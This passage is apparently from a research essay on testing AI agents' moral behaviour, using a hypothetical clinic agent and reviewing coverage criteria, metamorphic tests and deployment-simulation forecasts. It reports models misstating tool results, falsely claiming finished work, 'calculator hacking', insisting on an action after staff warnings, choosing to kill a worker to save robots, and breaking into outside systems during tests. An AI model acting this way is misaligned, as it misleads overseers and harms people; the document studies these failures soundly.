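Coverage therefore seems likely to help most with faults that appear only under a particular combination of listed factors, and to help little with faults that appear in many situations. The York trials are compatible with this, including the one by Proma and Alexander, who made each fault milder but did not make it depend on a rarer combination of circumstances. A better test would plant some faults that need one factor to appear and others that need two, three or four.

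### Neuron coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent to these trials for language models. They tested seven neuron coverage criteria on models including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, all small by current standards. They averaged each neuron's output over the whole text so that a long input would not be more likely to push a neuron over its threshold just because it had more tokens.

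To test whether coverage responds to errors, the researchers took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. In one copy, a small change made the model's answer wrong, such as "medicine" becoming "medicwne". The other copy had a similar change that left the answer right, such as "How" becoming "Htow". If a coverage criterion responds to errors, adding the copies that cause them should raise coverage more than adding the harmless copies.

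On average, the erroneous inputs added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless noise. One criterion counts neurons whose output exceeds the highest value seen in training. In Llama-type models, noise raised this measure by 21.8 percentage points and errors by 22.6, so almost the whole increase came from the inputs being new. Some criteria couldn't register errors at all, because the original inputs had already activated every neuron in BERT at the lowest threshold.

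The criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with sets made from slight variations on a small number of texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, and did about as well when the models wrote text. In a second experiment, sets drawn from two categories of text were expected to score higher than sets of the same size from one category, which were expected to score higher than smaller ones. They did in 30 of 33 comparisons.

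The clinic's developers might therefore learn from neuron coverage that their 576 scenarios are all variations on a few stories. Comparing embeddings of the scenarios would probably be easier, since it does not require access to the inside of the agent's model. Neither measure would show whether the scenarios are likely to make the agent fail.

The researchers also used coverage to guide the search for errors. They started with 1,000 inputs, made random changes such as replacing words with synonyms, and kept altering the inputs that raised coverage.

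| Method | Inputs that caused errors, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by basic neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by outputs above or below the training range | 1,815 |
| Guided by outputs above the training range | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

With all three criteria, the share of inputs that caused errors rose from 15.89 to 20.45 percent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 percent, but the results support the larger figure. Basic neuron coverage alone barely increased the share.

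This experiment gave each method the same number of inputs, whereas Hawkins and Alexander gave each method the same computing time. Measuring coverage also takes time, about four and a half minutes for all three criteria on classification tasks and more than two hours on tasks where the models wrote text. At its usual rate, random alteration would need about 12,900 inputs to produce 2,045 errors. Random alteration is the better choice if making and running the 2,900 extra inputs takes less time than measuring coverage on 10,000.

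A misspelling that changes how a model classifies a sentence is also very different from a moral failure. If the agent reads Ms Okafor's message correctly and still obeys the practice manager, the cause may be how it weighs her danger against the manager's order. These results give no reason to expect neuron coverage to detect that kind of failure, but they don't rule it out.

### Planting moral faults

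A matching moral experiment would use models trained to have known moral faults. Planting a behaviour is feasible, since Gupta and colleagues checked their test generator on a target with a planted habit of growing ever more enthusiastic. To test coverage, researchers would need many such models, each with a different fault, and several ways of choosing scenarios.

The clinic's developers could start with a pool of 2,000 scenarios and 80 faulty copies of the agent. One copy might always put management's orders first, and another might do so only when the patient who loses out is not part of the conversation. They would run the original agent and every copy on every scenario, 162,000 runs in total. A computer could then draw thousands of test sets from the recorded results, some chosen to cover pairs or triples of values and others at random, and work out which faults each set would have found.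 Hutchins and colleagues also saved effort by recording only once which tests detected each fault.

Judging the runs would take the most work. At one minute each, 162,000 judgments would take one person about a year and a half of working time, so an automatic judge would have to do most of them, with people checking a sample. The judgments should be easier than usual, because the judge would only have to decide whether the agent did what its planted fault makes it do, such as moving an appointment on management's orders, and not whether that was morally acceptable.

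The developers would need to test the original agent for comparison, because it will sometimes fail too. Otherwise, Hawkins and Alexander's log could show that a test found a planted fault when some other weakness had caused the accident. They would also need repeated runs, as in any mutation testing of a language model. Training might spread a fault further than they intended, so that a copy meant to neglect absent patients neglects everyone. They should check how often each fault appears across the pool before treating it as narrow.

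The number of faults matters more than the number of test sets. If one method finds 60 percent of faults and another finds 80 percent, a simple comparison needs about 80 faults per method to detect the difference reliably. Somewhat fewer may be enough if both methods are tested on the same faults. The York trials used seven faults and then three, so they could have detected only a very large difference in the share of faults found.

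The people who wrote the table of six factors would tend to invent faults that involve those factors, which would make coverage of the table look better than it is. Other people should therefore invent the faults without seeing the table, perhaps using complaints from patients and staff. Some of their faults would probably depend on things the table omits, such as a patient's age, and the generated scenarios might not expose those, however they are chosen. Adding real messages to the pool would show how many more faults the developers could find by going beyond their own list.

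## Can morally similar scenarios be treated as equivalent?

In ordinary software testing, the uniformity hypothesis is a guess that a program will handle every test in a class the same way. The hypothesis faces a further objection in moral testing, because some philosophers deny that any finite list of features can determine which cases are morally alike.

### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of this view, explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Its core is holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or make no difference at all. Reasons for belief work this way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason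 to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in its favour when the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life.

Suppose a man writes to the clinic agent that his wife has left home without her insulin, and asks whether she is there. The fact that he is her husband is a reason to answer, but if her record says she moved out last month because he threatened her, it becomes a reason to tell him nothing and alert the staff. Both versions have the same six values in the clinic's table: another patient, privacy against safety, danger to life, a request from a relative, a feature the agent must notice for itself, and an act that staff cannot undo. An agent that answers him in both versions would pass this cell if the generator wrote the first and fail if it wrote the second.

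The developers could add a seventh factor for whether the patient has reason to fear the person asking. Dancy uses promises to argue that such additions have no obvious stopping point. A promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless the act is immoral, or unless somebody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Philosophers call Dancy's position moral particularism. They call the opposing view, that moral thought depends on principles, generalism.

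### Replies to the objection

Holism alone doesn't imply that the list of exceptions is endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes reasons from the background conditions that switch them on or off (enablers and defeaters). Reasons could depend on such conditions and still follow rules, provided that someone can write the conditions down. For example, Kant arguably held that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

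The generalists McKeever and Ridge argue that wise people can reliably judge new situations, and that they could not do so unless there were finitely many possible reasons, enablers and defeaters. Critics reply that this overrates practical wisdom, which may fail in entirely new circumstances. Test designers are also most likely to leave out those circumstances.

Even a finite list could be far too long to test. If 20 yes-or-no conditions could each affect whether a reason applies, each of the clinic's 576 combinations would split into about a million scenarios (2²⁰). Philosophers on both sides generally accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. This guarantees that exact duplicates are morally alike, but grouping only exact duplicates would leave just as many distinct scenarios to test.

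The philosopher W. D. Ross proposed a much shorter list in 1930. He held that a few basic duties, such as keeping promises, acting justly and not causing harm, always carry some weight, while other reasons derive from them and vary. Whether the man asking is a woman's husband would then matter only if it affected how much an answer would help or harm her. This suggests building the clinic's table from basic duties instead of surface features such as who is asking. But Ross did not think that exceptionless rules could determine which duty takes priority in a conflict, so two scenarios with the same duties on each side may still call for different acts. Labelling scenarios by duty would also be hard, because deciding whether an act is just can be as difficult as resolving the dilemma.

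Dancy objects that even a virtue does not always give a reason to act. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. Garrett Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* defends a compromise called weak particularism, on which some features always count in the same direction and others do not. This would help developers a good deal in testing. If danger to life always counts against delay, they can treat it as one value and concentrate on varying features like family ties, whose significance depends on the story.

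People can also judge a new case by asking how it differs from a paradigm case, a clear example that nearly everyone judges alike. Dancy doubts that moral knowledge rests on a limited set of paradigms, but agrees that comparing cases helps, since a feature that mattered in one case might well matter in the next and is worth checking. Developers could build a test set this way by starting from Ms Okafor's case, in which almost anyone would keep her appointment, changing one thing at a time, and asking people after each change whether the answer still holds.

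Richard Holton's account of moral principles suggests why clear cases are easier to find in a test than in practice. He takes "lying is wrong" to contain an unspoken "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides it given the facts. The writer of a short scenario can meet that condition by leaving out any other morally relevant facts, but an agent with access to a whole inbox has to check whether there are any.

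### Grouping scenarios by how an agent fails

Developers can group scenarios by which ones a given agent gets wrong together, instead of by moral similarity. If the clinic agent reads only the latest message, it will miss both Ms Okafor's symptom and the note about the threatening husband. The two scenarios raise different moral questions, but this agent's failure on one predicts its failure on the other. Holism does not rule this out, because the grouping depends on a fact about the agent. However, developers would have to find these groups by experiment and might need new ones for a new model, and they would still need an oracle.

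*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium models on 90 dilemmas, with and without an explicit order of priorities, such as minimising harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. It called a result "correctable" if the model chose wrongly by that standard only without the instruction, and "uncorrectable" if it chose wrongly both times. The share of uncorrectable results ranged from 14.0 to 27.4 percent across models. In one such result, a model instructed to put humans first chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, reasoning that the robots could help rescue people in future.

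Four of the dilemmas set one life against five, and the instruction to minimise harm called for sacrificing the one in each. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a trolley in more than 90 percent of runs. When the sacrifice meant pushing someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten shifted towards doing nothing in more than half of their runs. Compliance fell sharply when it meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a healthy patient for organs. Developers who classified scenarios by the number of lives at stake would have grouped all four together, and the lever results would have been a very poor guide to how the models responded to the organ scenario.

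Many people would say the models were right not to kill the patient. They failed only by the standard in their instructions, so the result is better evidence about how to predict models' behaviour than about whether they behave well. Grouping scenarios by failure can also combine different problems. Singh and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a choice to let events take their course, and one model refused 19 percent of prompts. Its failures therefore include both refusals and bad choices, which would probably need different remedies.

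### Moral features buried in detail

Scenarios with similar moral content can also differ in how plainly they present it. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, several models lost ground to the public when irrelevant detail buried the moral features. The five skills tested were identifying those features, weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. A statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turned the judges' choices between pairs of answers into a score β for each system, with the public's score fixed at 0:

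chance that a model's answer beats the human answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β))

The table gives the scores for identifying moral features, with the corresponding chance of beating the human answer.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
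| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The human answers were better than typical ones, because the researchers picked the best of several for each vignette. For the second experiment, they had GPT-4o rewrite 30 unpublished stories, partly to remove morally loaded words, and a moral philosopher then chose 12. Professional philosophers answered these too, and the judges rated their answers no higher than the public's. Expertise may add little on everyday cases, or lay judges may not recognise it.

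The effects are large enough to reverse a ranking, but even Claude's answer won about two times in five. Irrelevant detail may not be the only cause, because the two experiments used different stories and different human answers. Most of the judges also lived in North America for one and in Britain for the other. A cleaner comparison would present every story in both forms.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* made that comparison with newer models. Each model listed the moral features of a vignette on its own, then again with an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added. The average similarity between the two lists was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model (1 means identical). Lists for unrelated vignettes averaged 0.57 to 0.69. This is good evidence that the models' lists mostly still described the same case, but a single missing feature would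 hardly lower the score. Suppose a model lists ten features of Ms Okafor's case, then repeats nine of them exactly and drops her chest pain. If the closest remaining feature has a similarity of 0.6 to the missing one, the average is still (9 × 1 + 0.6) ÷ 10 = 0.96.

A model may also name the same features in different versions of a scenario but decide differently. The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which reports that such additions can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. The clinic's developers should therefore compare the agent's decisions in each version, as well as the features it names.

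### Small edits and changes of viewpoint

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often verdicts change when the underlying conflict stays the same. They took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite each in 11 ways. Four other models then assigned the blame to the narrator, to the other party, to everyone or to no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict, on a smaller sample.

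| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same text run again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Free advice instead of a choice of verdicts | 55.0% |

Small edits changed verdicts no more than running the same text again did, which is reassuring for anyone who varies names and places to produce more scenarios. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, but those versions also removed the forum's slang, so the change of style may explain part of it. Some of the persuasive remarks can reasonably change a verdict. For example, "They've done this kind of thing before" is evidence about the other person, and a sensible judge might take it into account.

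Some remarks had the opposite of their intended effect. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the post ended with a statement that he had done nothing wrong instead of his original question, three models blamed him.

The changes were concentrated in doubtful cases. Across all the rewritten posts, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts against the other party. Of all the changes caused by rewriting, 58 percent changed whether the narrator was blamed. A tester who cares only whether the narrator was at fault would count only these as reversals.

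Running a scenario repeatedly only partly reveals these problems. GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on only 3.9 percent of posts over three runs, but changed 17.2 percent of its verdicts when the point of view changed. A clinic could therefore run one scenario 100 times, get the same good result every time, and still learn little about how the agent would respond if another patient described the same events.

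### Context that removes the conflict

Rewording can have even larger effects on agents that must act. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models on three workplace scenarios, each with five levels of stakes and five paraphrases per level, and ran every combination 100 times per model. For one model, the rate of action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases with identical stakes, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. These are the largest gaps from 15 comparisons per model, so they show how misleading a single wording can be but don't measure the typical difference between wordings.

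The researchers also tested whether models change their behaviour when they should. In the chemical spill scenario, an engineer asks the agent to intervene, but its instructions require a manager's approval. One version adds the approval, and another removes the need for urgent action. In both versions, everyone involved wants the same permitted outcome, so there is no dilemma. In the language of holism, the manager's approval is an enabler, meaning that it turns the engineer's request into a reason the agent may act on.

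The models' score for these clear cases is

P = 2c − 1

where c is the share of runs in which the model chose the option that everyone preferred. In a scenario about a financial company's privacy policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, which means it chose correctly in about 72 percent of runs. Its transcripts show it insisting on giving a customer specific information after the legal team had warned of errors in the company's documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. GPT-5.4 was unstable in the ambiguous version of this scenario but chose correctly every time once the context settled the matter.

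An agent that never changes its answer would look perfectly consistent across paraphrases but fail this test. The clinic's developers could add a message to Ms Okafor's scenario saying that a doctor has already phoned her and sent her to hospital. The nine o'clock appointment is then free, and an agent that still refuses to move it has learned to protect appointments whether or not patients need them.

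### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Moral disagreement makes the results of all these tests hard to judge. In the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 72 to 73 percent of the judges who compared the same two answers sided with the majority. If groups of that size had chosen at random, the average would have been a little over 60 percent. The judges therefore agreed more than chance would explain, but a single judge's verdict would be an unreliable test of whether an answer was right.

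Marking schemes written by experts have gaps too. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write their own schemes for 100 dilemmas from the MOREBENCH set. Schemes from three leading models included 84 to 89 percent of the experts' criteria, but the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72 percent against those criteria. The models also listed relevant considerations that the experts had left out. An 8-billion-parameter model captured 86 percent, so listing considerations may be easy, or the automatic judge may have counted matches too loosely. Either way, an answer can lose marks for omitting something the model would have mentioned if asked, and earn no marks for a good point the experts missed.

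Metamorphic testing avoids some of these difficulties by checking a relation between outputs instead of comparing one output with a correct answer. A tester may not know how many flights under £300 a website should find, but a search for flights under £200 should never find more. If it does, at least one of the results is wrong, whatever the correct numbers are.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to simulated crashes that a car cannot avoid in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drew four principles from sources including a worldwide survey of moral preferences and a German ethics commission's guidelines, then turned the principles into relations.

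- If two scenarios differ only in a personal characteristic such as age or gender, the car should behave identically.
- If a person and a pet are in danger, the car should be less likely to hit the person.
- If one lane has fewer people than the other, the number of casualties should not exceed the number in the emptier lane.
- The car should be more likely to hit pedestrians who are breaking traffic rules than pedestrians who are obeying them.

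In one simulation, the driving system hit a person and spared a boar. In another, with a woman ahead and a girl in the left lane, it tended to hit the girl. The second result alone doesn't establish unfairness, because the car might swerve left no matter who is there. Swapping the woman and the girl would show whether age made the difference, without anyone having to decide which of them the car should hit.

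Only the fairness relation really compares two scenarios. The others state which outcome is better within a single scenario, so they depend on a moral view. The rule about traffic offences is based partly on a survey in which 86 percent of people chose to hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. Someone who thinks that crossing on red doesn't make a life less worth protecting will reject that rule, and only people who accept the rule will count it as a failure when a car ignores the offence. The relations can also conflict. If one law-abiding pedestrian is in one lane and two offenders are in the other, the third relation implies that the car should hit the one, while the fourth implies that it should hit the two. Tang and colleagues avoid this for the third relation by keeping everything else equal between the lanes, but everything else is seldom equal in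 real situations.

Even the fairness relation depends on a moral judgment. In the clinic, it would flag any agent that treats a fourteen-year-old's request for privacy differently from a forty-year-old's, although a clinic may have good reasons to do so. Testers face similar choices when they add context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varies dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking a rule, describing suffering vividly, or using the relationship between the people involved, without changing the physical consequences. A tester who expected the same verdict in every version would be rejecting the view that people owe more to some people than to others.

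The most useful relations for the clinic are ones that people accept even when they disagree about the dilemma. Replacing Ms Okafor's name with another patient's should not change whether the patient keeps the appointment. Making her symptoms worse should never make the agent more willing to delay her. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses a relation of the second kind, which requires behaviour to move in only one direction as the stakes rise. Behaviour came close to meeting this requirement in 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario. The developers should write down who accepted each relation and why, so that a patient or regulator can challenge it.

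Because an agent's behavior varies from run to run, the developers have to compare rates. Telling a 10 percent rate of delay from 20 percent takes about 200 runs of each version. The developers also need some cases with agreed answers, since an agent that always obeys the practice manager would satisfy the relation about names.

### How many variants each cell needs

How much the developers learn from extra runs of one scenario depends on how far results differ between variants in the same cell. Let ρ be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between variants, with the rest due to chance between runs. If the developers run k variants r times each, the results are worth about

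k × r ÷ (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

independent tests. The published scores for stability and decisiveness in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* imply a ρ of about 0.24 for Llama 3.3 on the privacy policy scenario and about 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one about selling upgrades. The table shows what 100 runs in a cell are worth if ρ is 0.3.

| Variants | Runs of each | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|
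| 1 | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Those values of ρ come from paraphrases of one story. Different stories with the same six values would probably differ more, which makes variety even more useful.

The number of variants also determines which weaknesses the developers are likely to find. If the agent always fails on a certain share of the possible variants in a cell, and the developers draw variants at random, their chance of finding a failure depends on that share and on how many variants they draw.

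| Share of variants that cause failure | Variants for a 95% chance of finding one | Total for 576 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 6,336 |
| 10% | 29 | 16,704 |
| 1% | 299 | 172,224 |

Testing five variants per cell leaves a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of missing a weakness that affects a tenth of the cell's variants. If 16,704 scenarios are too many to judge, the developers could test fewer combinations with more variants of each. Using 29 variants for each of 60 combinations that cover every triple of values would take 1,740 scenarios. The developers would be less likely to catch failures that occur only when four particular factors combine, but they would learn much more about whether the scenarios in each cell can be treated as equivalent.

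They could also start with five variants everywhere and add more where the results differ. Repeated runs can help them choose where, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were more likely to change on posts where a model was already inconsistent. The correlation was only 0.23 to 0.49 across models, so some cells with steady results should get extra variants too.

The effect of small edits suggests that names and places need little variation. The developers should put more effort into varying who tells the story, how much irrelevant material surrounds the moral feature, and which earlier message contains it. They can keep the instructions and output format that the agent will have in deployment, and repeat a sample of the tests whenever either changes. Each cell should also include at least one version with an added fact that ought to change the agent's decision. If people agree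 that the fact calls for a different act, as with the threatening husband, the developers should record it as a new factor and report results for the two versions separately, because an average would hide that an agent handles one well and the other badly.

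## Test results compared with records of deployed systems

The most direct way to check a test set is to write down the failure rates it implies, release the agent and count the failures. OpenAI has done this for several versions of its GPT-5 model, using tests made from past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

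### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Discard the current model's reply and have the new model answer instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
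5. After release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

A clinic replacing its agent could likewise replay last month's messages to the new agent and grade the responses. Nobody would have to invent situations or choose factors to vary, and the test would have the same mix of situations as the inbox. Coverage would depend on how many messages the developers replay and how well the graders recognise a failure. A clinic without an agent would have to start from messages that receptionists answered.

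The replay changes only one reply, so it can't show how a mistake by the new model would affect the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Simulating several turns may still help with the clinic agent, because each booking it moves changes what happens next.

### How accurate the forecasts were

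The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to falsely claiming to have finished work. For nine of them, OpenAI also had a more traditional test, Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

The researchers first checked whether each method could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared nine kinds of misbehaviour across three changes of model, and in 13 of the 27 comparisons the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). Across all the tracked misbehaviours, the simulation was right for 84 percent of changes that large.

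Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change. In the other ten comparisons, Challenging Prompts was right seven times and the simulation nine times, a much smaller gap that rests on few cases.

A stronger baseline is the assumption that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but it was no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). The forecast was more accurate for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before release which rates will change this much, so developers can't limit the simulation to the misbehaviours where it is likely to be more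 accurate.

The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

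The simulation correctly predicted that the rate in the first row would triple. Its worst failure was in the last row, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong.

A few common misbehaviours largely determine the overall score. The simulation would have scored better on average than the previous model's rates if fabricated facts had been excluded, and much worse if the tool results had been excluded. Twenty categories are therefore too few to show which method is better.

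Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates over three releases. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates.

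The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts, the ones discussed here, after the release but before looking at the results. This is a much stricter test than most evaluations of AI models get. A clinic could run a similar test with little effort by writing down the failure rate it expects for each kind of situation and comparing it with the actual rate a month later.

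### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, so any difference from its actual failure rates came from the replay. To measure the effect of the change in what people asked, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations.

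Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. In this case, conversations with one model were a good sample of those its successor would face. The researchers caution that this may not hold if a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't, since people will then give it new kinds of tasks.

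Replay is harder when the agent uses tools. If the clinic's new agent looks at the calendar during a replay, it should see the calendar as it stood when the message arrived, and it must not move any real appointments. OpenAI faced the same problem when replaying about 120,000 records of its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. It used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, and gave that model the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services.

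Another model then tried to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A dated copy of the clinic's calendar and inbox would probably improve realism more than better-written scenarios would.

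### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for such logs. WildChat's users received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in real use.

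The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average for the three newest models. For misaligned behaviour, such as concealing uncertainty, the average error was a factor of 3.6 with access to the model's private reasoning and 4.0 without it. Ninety-five percent of all predictions were within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues, who calculated the error slightly differently, found an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat predictions were surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old, and they give outsiders a rough idea of which failures are common.

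In the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed a task, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. This figure can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6, which includes all six categories, so a few very large errors probably dominate it. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting. Public chats are a poor substitute for a clinic agent's inbox because the agent works through tools all day.

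Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four companies by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, in which an AI auditor invents high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings of these models had a rank correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare and serious misconduct. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, and any two measures that improve with each release will produce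 similar rankings. In any case, agreement about which model is better does not show how often either will fail in a clinic.

### What logs contain of moral situations

None of OpenAI's 20 categories describes a moral situation such as a conflict between one patient's needs and a manager's order. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt to find moral content in real use. They took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which a reply required judgment rather than facts alone. They then used language models to identify the values each reply expressed, which produced the list of 3,307 values from which Zhang and colleagues later built their test questions.

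The most common values were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 percent of these conversations, professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04 percent of the time. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 percent of conversations, typically when the user wanted harmful or explicit material. Undesirable values such as "dominance" mostly occurred about 0.01 percent of the time, which would be about 30 conversations in the sample.

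The 3.0 percent is the share of conversations in which Claude objected. An agent objects only to problems it has noticed, so the figure does not measure how often moral conflicts arise. If the clinic agent gave Ms Okafor's appointment to Mr Hale without noticing a problem, this method might record strong support for the practice manager and a value such as efficiency, but the results would not show the moral conflict. To find it, someone would have to examine the request and everything the agent could have read, as well as the reply.

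Privacy rules remove further cases. Huang and colleagues deleted any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, because it might identify someone. The reason is good, but the deletion also removes the categories seen exactly once, which the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass depends on. The estimate for such a list would be zero, however much the sample had missed. The clinic could keep private counts of these rare categories even if it never published what they were.

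Some conversations never enter a study. Williams and colleagues used only conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for their most sensitive questions. In a clinic, for example, the messages that patients ask staff to delete could be the most important ones to include in a moral test set.

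Other moral problems become visible only over a long conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real use, describes conversations of ten to more than 200 exchanges in which people kept asking an AI whether their spending, dating or career choices were acceptable. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its judgments. Each answer might look harmless to a grader who read it alone, so a test with a single decision or a replay of a single reply would not reveal the pattern.

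### Why severe cases are nearly absent

Severe failures are rare, so even large samples contain few or none. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of containing. They suggest sampling dangerous-looking conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct the rates, but someone must first recognise which conversations look dangerous.

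They also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If the search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, this rules out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003 percent. But a failure at that rate would still happen about twice a year in a clinic that receives 200 messages a day. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

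Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the scale such searches can require. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability, the company searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found four incidents of that severity, or about one in 120 million records. The records came largely from testing and training, so this rate does not measure how often customers encounter such behaviour. All four incidents came from tests by one partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. An ordinary random sample would almost certainly have missed them, while a search of tests with internet access could find them quickly.

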